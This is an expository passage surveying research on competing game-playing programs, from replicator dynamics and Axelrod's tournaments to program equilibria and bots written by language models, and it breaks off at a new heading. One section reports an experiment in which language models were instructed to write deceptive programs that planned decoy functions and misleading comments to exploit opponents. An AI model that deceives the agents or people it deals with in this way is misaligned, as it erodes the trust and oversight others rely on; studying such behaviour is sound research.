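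The order of the rock-paper-scissors results is uncertain. The evolutionary search's worst loss has a margin of error of about 20 points, which is larger than its 12-point lead over the rewriting oracle. The paper also gives the number of runs as five in one place and three in another. Hennes and colleagues tried 14 variants against the same 43 bots, so the best variants' scores are probably somewhat inflated.

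Some of those variants differed in which opponents the model was shown. The equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest bot, as it did with the fourth Core War bot. The rewriting oracle's worst loss was 183 when it was given only the code of bots with substantial weight, and 38 when it was given the code of the top five. With written summaries instead of code, however, its worst loss was 185 for the top five and 32 for every bot in the mix. What the model is shown clearly matters, but these results do not support a simple rule.

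### Adding champions to the test set

FAMOU, a system that Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, adapted to competitive games, does not calculate an equilibrium. It sets the weights by simpler rules. The game is a simulated contest between two teams of three boats, each of which tries to capture the other's flag. A language model rewrites complete strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, starting from four that people wrote. Li and colleagues made three changes to the usual evolutionary search:

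- Each new champion joins the opponents that later candidates have to face, with a high weight.
- The opponent that the champion does worst against gets double weight. With five equally weighted opponents, its share rises from 20% to 40%, and the others fall to 15% each.
- Promising programs play 20 games per opponent before the search accepts them as champions. Quick tests of three games had almost no correlation with the results of longer ones.

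The comparison systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, kept a fixed set of opponents. Each of the three systems ran three times, with 400 rounds of rewriting per run, and then played five opponents from training and five held-out ones. The table shows the results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Wins against seen opponents | Wins against unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
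| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve was slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents it had trained on, and far worse against new ones. A researcher who tested only on the training opponents would have picked the wrong system. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, FAMOU's win rate against new opponents was 53% and ShinkaEvolve's was 34%. A program from FAMOU came first with physical boats and third in simulation at a 2026 competition, where other teams supplied the opponents.

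The experiments don't clearly show how much of this comes from the growing set of opponents. The systems ran for the same number of rounds, but FAMOU used more computing because it played many extra games. Li and colleagues removed each change in turn, but ran each reduced version only once. On a score that combines wins and margins, the full system reached 0.52, compared with 0.45 without new champions among the opponents and 0.39 without the longer tests. Removing all three changes gave 0.43, better than removing only the longer tests. Either the changes interact or single runs vary too much to rank them. Some of FAMOU's advantage may come from measuring its candidates more accurately.

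The unseen opponents also somewhat resembled those in training. All were hand-written programs, and several used related techniques for assigning roles and avoiding enemies. The test therefore shows that FAMOU's performance carried over to similar new opponents, but nobody trained a program specifically to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo.

### Strategies the oracle cannot find

Every method in this section can only assign weights to strategies that an oracle has already found. If an oracle could write only bombers, scanners and replicators, it would never produce the fourth bot, and PSRO would stop at the mix of the other three. Bighashdel and colleagues call such a result a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*. The term means only that a search with the available resources found no improvement.

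AlphaStar's designers faced this problem. A network that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't yet learned to use them. It would need thousands of suitable actions in a row before aircraft helped it win, and random exploration almost never produces them. Exploiters that learned in the same way would have had the same difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained every network to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games, and penalised it during later training for straying too far from human play. In their simplified tests, agents trained without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1540 for those that used it fully. That gap is almost five times as large as the gain from adding exploiters.

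Hennes and colleagues' results also suggest that the oracle matters a lot. Their neural-network version of PSRO used the same kind of outer loop as the language-model versions but lost heavily to the contest bots. Language models start with extensive human knowledge about games and programming, including published strategies for rock-paper-scissors. That knowledge helps most where people have already written about good strategies, as Dharna and colleagues suspect for Car Tag.

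A single model may also leave the same gap in every bot it writes, so adding more of its bots doesn't necessarily make the pool more complete. For example, only a separately trained adversary, playing the same role as one of AlphaStar's main exploiters, exposed KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. An author is more likely to find such gaps by using oracles that search in different ways, such as other models, training from a different starting point, or human programmers.

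## How the mix of programs in a population changes

Some authors copy a bot that is doing well instead of writing a new one, which changes the opponents that everyone else's bots meet. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study competition between animals, describes how the mix of strategies changes when successful ones spread.

### The replicator equation

Let xᵢ be the share of a population that uses bot i, fᵢ that bot's average payoff against opponents drawn at random from the population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The *replicator equation* is

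dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A bot's share therefore grows at a rate equal to its payoff above the average.

Suppose a population consists of 60% bombers, 20% scanners and 20% replicators. With win rate minus loss rate as the payoff, each type earns 0 against itself, and the averages are:

- Bomber: 0.2 × 0.46 − 0.2 × 0.20 ≈ +0.05
- Scanner: −0.6 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.46 ≈ −0.18
- Replicator: 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.46 ≈ +0.03

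Every win is another program's loss, so the population's average payoff is 0 and each program's payoff is also its growth rate. After one step of length 1, the shares are about 63%, 16% and 21%.

Bombers keep spreading at first, although they are already more common than in the equilibrium mix. But they depend on scanners for their wins, and as scanners become rare, replicators start to displace bombers. Once replicators outnumber bombers, scanners recover, and then bombers do too. In continuous time, the shares circle the equilibrium of 41% bombers, 18% scanners and 41% replicators forever, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem implies. Bombers and replicators each swing between about 20% and 65% of the population, and scanners between 5% and 41%.

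If the population changes in separate generations instead, the swings grow. A small population can then lose a type altogether. If the last scanner disappears, no remaining type beats the replicators, and they replace the bombers.

### Evolutionary stability

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a test of whether a strategy can keep out newcomers. Let u(a, b) be the payoff to a against b. A strategy s is *evolutionarily stable* if every other strategy t meets one of two conditions:

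- u(s, s) > u(t, s), so newcomers do worse against the residents than the residents do against each other.
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t), so newcomers do equally well against the residents, but the residents do better against the newcomers.

In both cases a small group of newcomers shrinks. No single Core War bot in the example is stable, because each loses to another. The equilibrium mix isn't stable either, because every bot breaks even against the mix and against itself. If a few extra bombers were added, their share would at first neither fall back nor grow.

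### When both players can gain

In a zero-sum game, the average payoff is 0 whatever the mix. In other games, the average can depend on the mix. The best-known example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by defecting, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators.

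In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds, so a bot can respond to a defection later. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds, it compares with a bot that always defects as follows:

| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 600 | 199 |
| **Always defect** | 204 | 200 |

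Each bot can keep out a very small number of the other, but in a large population with random pairing, tit for tat spreads once its share exceeds about 0.25%. The 600 points it earns in an occasional match with its own kind make up for the one point it loses against each defector.

Tit for tat is still not evolutionarily stable. A bot that always cooperates also earns 600 in every match against tit for tat or a copy of itself, so its share can drift upwards by chance. If it becomes common enough, defectors can spread by exploiting it. Tit for tat is also vulnerable when the length of the match is known in advance, because a copy that defects only in the last round earns 602 against it.

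### Axelrod's tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes two tournaments that tested these ideas on programs by many authors. Fourteen game theorists and other researchers entered the first, and Axelrod added a program that moved at random. Every program played every other for 200 rounds. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per match. The top eight programs were all *nice*, Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect.

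Axelrod sent a detailed analysis of the first tournament to the entrants in the second, which drew 62 programs from six countries. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors, and they did not know how long the matches would last. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

Other authors drew different lessons from the first results. Some wrote more forgiving programs, such as *tit for two tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have beaten tit for tat in the first tournament. Others wrote programs to exploit this forgiveness. One, Tester, defected in the first round and, if the opponent did not retaliate, soon began to defect in every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliated against Tester and finished 24th. Tester came 46th because its defections lost it too many points against other opponents.

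Axelrod then simulated what would happen if authors copied the successful entries. In each generation, a program's share grew or shrank in proportion to its average score against the current mix. This rule is the replicator equation in discrete steps. Axelrod called the simulation *ecological* because it changed the shares of existing programs but never introduced new ones.

By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the entries had almost disappeared. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, gained ground for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, its score fell, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit for tat led throughout, and by then it was growing faster than any other program.

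### Different entrants and rules

The ecological simulation shows how the entries fare as the weak ones disappear, but all its results depend on which programs entered. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that two low-ranking programs largely determined the order of the top eight in the first tournament. Tit for tat scored 597 against one of them, while six of the other seven nice programs scored 309 or less against it.

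They also recalculated the first tournament as a two-stage contest, for every way of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of cases, but won only 11% of the tournaments, while another program won 30%. Most finalists were nice and cooperated with one another almost throughout, so a few points often decided the final. Tit for tat comes last if programs are ranked by matches won, because it can never outscore its opponent. The number of matches won doesn't matter in the replicator equation, where a program spreads by earning points, even if its opponents earn more.

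Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the tournament's surviving Fortran code 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally came third, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could plausibly have had another winner. Tit for tat remained hard to beat when the researchers added as many as four newer strategies. But it dropped out of the top sixteen in a field of 272 strategies, where most of the additions came from later research. Eleven of those sixteen were strategies that computers had optimised by training.

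Errors also hurt tit for tat. If two copies play each other and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another error breaks the pattern. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, tit for tat fell below tenth place among the original entries. Borufsen's program, which is designed to escape such alternation, ranked above it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the original entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

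### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a way for one player to control how the two players' scores are related. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that such a strategy needs to consider only the previous round, yet can enforce a linear relation between the two average payoffs in an infinitely repeated game. These are *zero-determinant strategies*. An *extortionate* one enforces

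a − 1 = χ (b − 1)

where a is its own average payoff per round, b is the opponent's, and 1 is the payoff from mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. Tit for tat is the limiting case χ = 1, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

The table shows a strategy with χ = 3. For each outcome, the middle column gives the extortioner's payoff above 1, minus three times the opponent's payoff above 1.

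| Previous round | Difference | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

Each value in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus the difference divided by 26. Over a long match, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so these additions average zero. The differences therefore also average zero, so a − 1 equals 3(b − 1) whatever the opponent does.

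The opponent's best response is to cooperate every round, which earns it 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. The extortioner never does worse than its opponent in the long run, but this doesn't help it spread. Two extortioners can satisfy the equation for both sides only if each earns 1. An extortioner also earns 1 against tit for tat, because tit for tat keeps the two scores equal. A few extortioners in a population of tit for tat therefore earn 1 while the residents earn 3 from each other. In a population of extortioners, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.91 while the residents earn about 1.

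Soon after zero-determinant strategies were discovered, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament that included them. Knight and colleagues added that tournament's entries to Axelrod's second field and found the zero-determinant strategies scattered across the ranking. The overall winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy, which gives up some of its own payoff to restore cooperation.

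Extortion can work better against an opponent that learns. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against programs. When matches were long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. The people adapted to programs that stayed fixed, whereas extortioners in a population meet each other more often as their numbers grow.

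### Southampton's team

A program can avoid this problem by treating its own kind differently from other programs. In a 2004 tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, some moves went wrong at random and entrants could submit several programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the winning entry from the University of Southampton.

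Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to its teammates. Ordinary members then cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders, which lowered the outsiders' scores. When they recognised their team's leader, they cooperated while it defected, giving it 5 points a round and themselves none. The leader played tit for tat against outsiders. It won the tournament with 13% more points than the best program from outside the team.

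The Southampton researchers say they entered four teams of 28 programs, but *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* counts only 60 Southampton programs among 223 entries. By either count, Southampton's programs made up a large part of the field. Rogers and colleagues needed far fewer programs in later experiments. A team member won 96% of tournaments when one leader and four members played among 18 other programs, with one move in ten going wrong.

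A team of five won 94% of ecological tournaments at the same error rate, although one might expect it to fail as Harrington did, because the members that sacrifice themselves would die out. These members lost points to their leader but gained more from each other, since random errors did not interrupt their cooperation as they did for other programs. In the ordinary tournament, all four ranked directly behind the leader. Without errors, other programs can also sustain cooperation, and the team's advantage is smaller. Rogers and colleagues cite work in which ecological rules moderately weakened teams under those conditions.

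### Strategies written by language models

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) repeats this kind of simulation with strategies written by language models. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The models described 25 strategies of each type in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into Python code. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt, including one that asked the model to criticise and improve its strategy.

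They then simulated populations with a *Moran process*, which works as follows:

1. Twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, all play each other. Before each match, a player draws a random strategy of its type.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a chance proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random.
3. These steps repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

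*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often aggressive players took over a population that started with four players of each type. Each range covers the three kinds of prompt. If payoffs made no difference, aggressive players would take over 33% of the time.

| Model | Without errors | With 10% errors |
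|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19% | 16–28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16% | 15–37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every case. Errors weakened this effect, perhaps because they make deliberate defections harder to tell from accidents, as Willis and colleagues suggest. Some of the differences between models may reflect programming skill, because in the newer study a model from each company also wrote the code for that company's strategies.

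Which type spreads also depends on the starting mix. With ChatGPT-4o's basic prompt, aggressive players earned 1.81 per round against each other, while cooperative players earned 1.55 against them, so aggression is stable once almost everyone is aggressive. But cooperative players earned 3.00 against each other, while aggressive players earned 2.09 against them. In a large population of just these two types, aggression would spread only if more than about 78% of players were already aggressive. Asking ChatGPT-4o to improve its strategies raised the aggressive players' payoff against cooperative ones to 2.57, mainly because the revised strategies cooperated more.

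Cooperation did much worse in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write 9,216 strategies, half selfish and half collective, for three games about shared resources. They simulated 512 users who each chose a model and a selfish or collective attitude, and sometimes copied a more successful user's choice. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

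| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The first game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective players by chance, and their high payoffs encourage others to copy them. Players see only how many others cooperated, so they cannot punish one defector without hurting everyone else. The two-player results therefore don't carry over to large anonymous groups, even with similar models.

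A program gains less by exploiting others if every player has to run the same program. In Gallego (2026), *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes one program for all ten players in a shared environment and revises it to raise their average reward. A program that exploits other players can therefore exploit only copies of itself, and no rival can spread by doing better than the average. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instead apply the replicator equation to programs that can read each other's source code.

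The populations in the Willis studies can change only through copying and chance, because the researchers fix the set of strategies in advance. If models write new strategies in every generation, their writing habits can also change the mix. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) identifies this problem in a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the better half of the players survived each generation and advised the new ones. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, but the models might have drifted in those directions without any selection. The market study therefore includes a control population in which success does not affect survival.

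## Programs that can read or reconstruct their opponent's code

Most of the bots described so far see only their opponent's moves. In an *open-source game*, each bot also receives the opponent's source code and can search it, run it or prove things about it before choosing a move. This hurts any predictable bot in a zero-sum game, but it can make cooperation safe in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Matching pennies with open code

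In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match, and loses a point to the second if they differ. If the first player's bot follows a fixed rule, however complicated, the second bot can win every game by running that rule to predict the first bot's choice and showing the opposite side.

If both bots try to predict each other by running the other's code, neither ever makes a choice. The first runs the second, which begins by running the first, and so on without end. Faster computers wouldn't help, because no pair of predictable choices satisfies both players. Contests therefore need a rule for programs that do not finish. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with the game theorist, describes an open-source prisoner's dilemma contest in which any bot that ran for too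 long would be disqualified.

The safe strategy is to choose at random. If a bot shows heads half the time, a reader of its code learns the probabilities but not the next coin, and so can't win more than half the games. A bot that shows heads 60% of the time loses 60% of its games to a reader, or 0.2 points per game. This loss is the bot's exploitability, which an opponent can calculate from the code without playing a match. The opponent must also be unable to predict the random draws. If a bot computes them from a starting number written in its code, an opponent can compute them too.

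### Cooperating with exact copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs instead of moves. His main example is a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma:

*If the opponent's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, both cooperate and earn 3 points. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Unlike tit for tat, which needs later rounds to retaliate, this program retaliates within the same round. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s.

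Tennenholtz also proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it must give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the equilibrium, all players submit the same program, which plays its player's part in the outcome if all the programs are identical and otherwise punishes anyone who submitted a different one.

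The theorem allows cooperation, but mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. In another equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, earning 1.5 and 4 points respectively. In matching pennies, only a payoff of zero for both players meets the theorem's condition, so letting programs read each other's code cannot improve on flipping a fair coin.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares text. One extra space makes two programs different, and so does a changed comment, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Two programs that implement the same idea but are written differently would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a population of such bots to a war between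 incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it could include only programs known in advance.

Programs that compare code more loosely are easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls an earlier contest from around 2014 in which many bots searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write bots that cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. In ten matches of 20 rounds between independently written bots, 85.5% of moves were cooperative. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so two bots that ignored each other's code could have done just as well. None of the opponents pretended to be similar.

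### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

Barasz and colleagues designed *FairBot*, a program that considers how its opponent will behave rather than comparing text. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

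It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each cooperates only if the other provably does. The answer comes from *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem states, it can also prove P. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev discovered, goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows directly from FairBot's code, so the formal system can prove it.
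3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both bots find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because they act on a proof of cooperation and defect only if they find none. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation and notes that the last step again relies on the system proving only true statements. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

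Against a bot that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and earns 3 when it could defect and earn 5. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* keeps FairBot's condition for cooperating and also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a bot that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, while FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass. Some such test against a third program is necessary because a bot that checks only whether the opponent cooperates with it cannot distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, since both provably cooperate with it.

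Even PrudentBot is not the best reply to every opponent, because for any bot, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. The practical limits are more serious. An unlimited search for proofs may never end, so a working FairBot has to stop at some maximum proof length. Barasz and colleagues show that cooperation survives if the maximum is large enough, but they concede that the search might take impractically long. They also assume that the programs' code is exchanged with perfect reliability. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its behaviour.

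### Cooperating after a simulation

A simulation needs no proof, but two simulators can run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small change:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

When two of these bots meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so with ε = 5% a chain contains 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so the first program cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with each simulation standing in for an earlier round. With ε = 5%, a bot that always defects against one of these bots meets cooperation one time in twenty and averages 1.2 points, whereas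 it would get 3 by cooperating.

The table shows how the four bots treat three kinds of opponent.

| Bot | A slightly edited copy | A bot that always cooperates | A bot that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulating bot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

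Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating bot and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if it only requires its opponent to be very likely, rather than certain, to defect against a defector. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

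With three players, the simulating bot's simulations multiply because it has two opponents to simulate. Each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 5% that is 1.9, so there are about 600 simulations ten levels down. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many levels of simulation to run and passes on a shortened list, so every simulation has fewer levels left than the one that started it. This lets simulating bots reach nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, no bot that relies on simulation can reach certain of these outcomes.

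### Language models in open-source games

People designed all these bots for a single known game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested what language models do with open code when nobody tells them which method to use. They first checked whether models can read such programs by giving them the code of 239 strategies and asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

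In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players over ten rounds. Before each round after the first, it saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. During play, each program also received the opponent's current code. The researchers gave the model one of three instructions:

- *Payoff maximisers* were told only to score as highly as possible.
- *Cooperative* agents were to score highly while cooperating where they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent.
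- *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent, including through the appearance of their code.

The two games were the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid with a red and a blue coin. A player earns a point for picking up either coin, but if it is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

GPT-4o judged what each new program was trying to do. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that often tried to mislead. Payoff maximisers mixed exploitation with defence, and cooperative agents rarely attempted exploitation. These rates measure intentions more than success, because they partly reflect the agents' instructions and because GPT-4o also read each agent's private description of its plan. In the scores, cooperative agents lost a moderate amount to the other two types, and deceptive agents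 did not do much better than their opponents.

In the Coin Game, one model wrote a deceptive program to exploit an opponent that always followed the same greedy rule. The model copied that rule into its program, which used it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result. This is the same attack used against predictable bots in matching pennies. The plan also called for a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contained neither.

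Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in the replicator equation to plot how a population of the three types would change. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these end points approximate program equilibria, but they hold only within a pool of three types written by the same model.

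Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced where each program used its opponent's text, and found that programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and do not need its code. The model still adapted to its opponent between rounds, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later strategies to be independent of the opponent's previous program. The experiment's design may partly explain the shift. In the first round the model had no earlier program or results to study, so it could respond to its opponent only by writing a program that did so during play.

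### Showing the code only to the author

In CodeClash, models revise their bots between rounds and normally cannot see each other's code. Yang and colleagues lifted this restriction for Core War. Before each round, they gave each model its rival's program from the previous round. Each pair of the three models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds.

| Model | Rounds won with open code | Change from hidden code (points) | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code |
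|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 | 52.9% |

GPT-5 gained the most, although it opened the copy of its opponent's code least often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened it almost every time and gained nothing. A model that opens the file evidently still has to find a weakness in the code and write a program that exploits it. The copy is also one round old, so the opponent may have changed its program since.

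The table does not show that reading code is useless, though. The models played only each other, so one model's gain had to be another's loss, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have done worse without reading its opponents' code. The changes may also be largely due to chance. Each model played 300 rounds, but in two-player Core War the winner changes from one round to the next only 18.2% of the time, so the 300 rounds amount to far fewer independent results. It is also puzzling that GPT-5 won more rounds than Claude Sonnet 4.5 even when code was hidden, because Yang and colleagues' main Core War ratings put GPT-5 442 points lower.

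### Rebuilding a hidden bot from its behaviour

An author who cannot see a bot's code may still be able to reconstruct it. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75 bots that language models had written for CodeClash, 15 in each of five games, not including Core War. A model had five rounds to write a program that behaved like a hidden bot. In each round, it received records of 20 matches between the hidden bot and various opponents. It could also write up to five *probes*, which are opponents designed to bring out informative behaviour.

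The researchers scored the reconstruction by giving it the situations the hidden bot had faced in other matches and comparing the two programs' actions. The distance is 0 if the actions are identical and 1 if they are completely different. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small difference, and folding instead of betting counts as 1. The main result is the percentage by which the model reduced the distance to the hidden bot, compared with a simple starter program. If the starter program is at a distance of 0.50 and the reconstruction at 0.14, the model has reduced the distance by 72%.

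That was the average for GPT-5, the best of the twelve models in the main comparison. The weakest, GPT-oss-120b, closed 34%. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a different coding tool and more reasoning. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they use each model's best round. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the reconstructions ended up worse than an earlier version.

Watching the bot was nearly as informative as probing it. GPT-5's average distance was 0.15 with probes and 0.16 without. Probes helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but usually only a little, and mostly for the stronger models. As a probe, GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to put the hidden bot in many different situations. Weaker models often submitted probes that stood still.

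A second experiment tested whether a reconstruction of a bot's code helps to beat that bot. Five models wrote programs to play against 20 of the hidden bots, over five rounds of 30 games. The models saw either no information about the opponent's code, the reconstruction, or the true code. Every model won more games with the reconstruction than with no information, and won the most with the true code.

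Weaker models benefited most from the true code. It gave the two strongest challengers a large advantage at first, but that advantage shrank as they learned to beat the same bots from match results alone. Two of the weaker models hardly improved without the code, so for them the advantage lasted. Rahmani and colleagues also report larger gains for models that had won less without information. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain is the win rate with information minus the win rate without it, so an unluckily low score without information produces a larger gain.

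### How far secrecy protects a bot

Hiding the code gives a bot some protection, since every challenger benefited more from the true code than from a reconstruction. But this protection weakens as opponents see more matches, and a strong author may no longer need the code after only a few rounds of results. Rahmani and colleagues also found almost no relation between a hidden bot's strength and how much of its behaviour the models recovered, although all their hidden bots were among the strongest in their pools.

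These experiments favoured the attacker because the hidden bots never changed, did not try to conceal anything and did not react to probes. For the second experiment, Rahmani and colleagues also chose the bots that the models had reconstructed best. An author who revises a bot after every round makes any reconstruction or stolen copy out of date. Code that a bot rarely uses also stays secret longer. If a snake has a special routine for a nearly full board, and no recorded match got that far, the reconstruction will lack it. Even that routine is not safe if a similar program is public, because an attack developed on one program can work on another, as the attack on KataGo did.

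The best protection in a zero-sum game is a strategy that loses nothing when opponents know it, such as flipping a fair coin in matching pennies. In games too complicated for anyone to calculate such a strategy, secrecy is a useful but temporary substitute. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, a bot that hides its code gives up the cooperation that open code makes possible, because FairBot cannot prove that it will cooperate and Oesterheld's bot cannot run it.

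## Language models that revise their programs between matches

A language model that loses a round can write a different program for the next one without learning anything from the loss. It adapts only if it uses the records of its matches to write a better program than it would have written without them. Since late 2025, researchers have tried to distinguish adaptation from mere rewriting by having models revise their programs against each other and against opponents that never change.

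### The CodeClash tournaments

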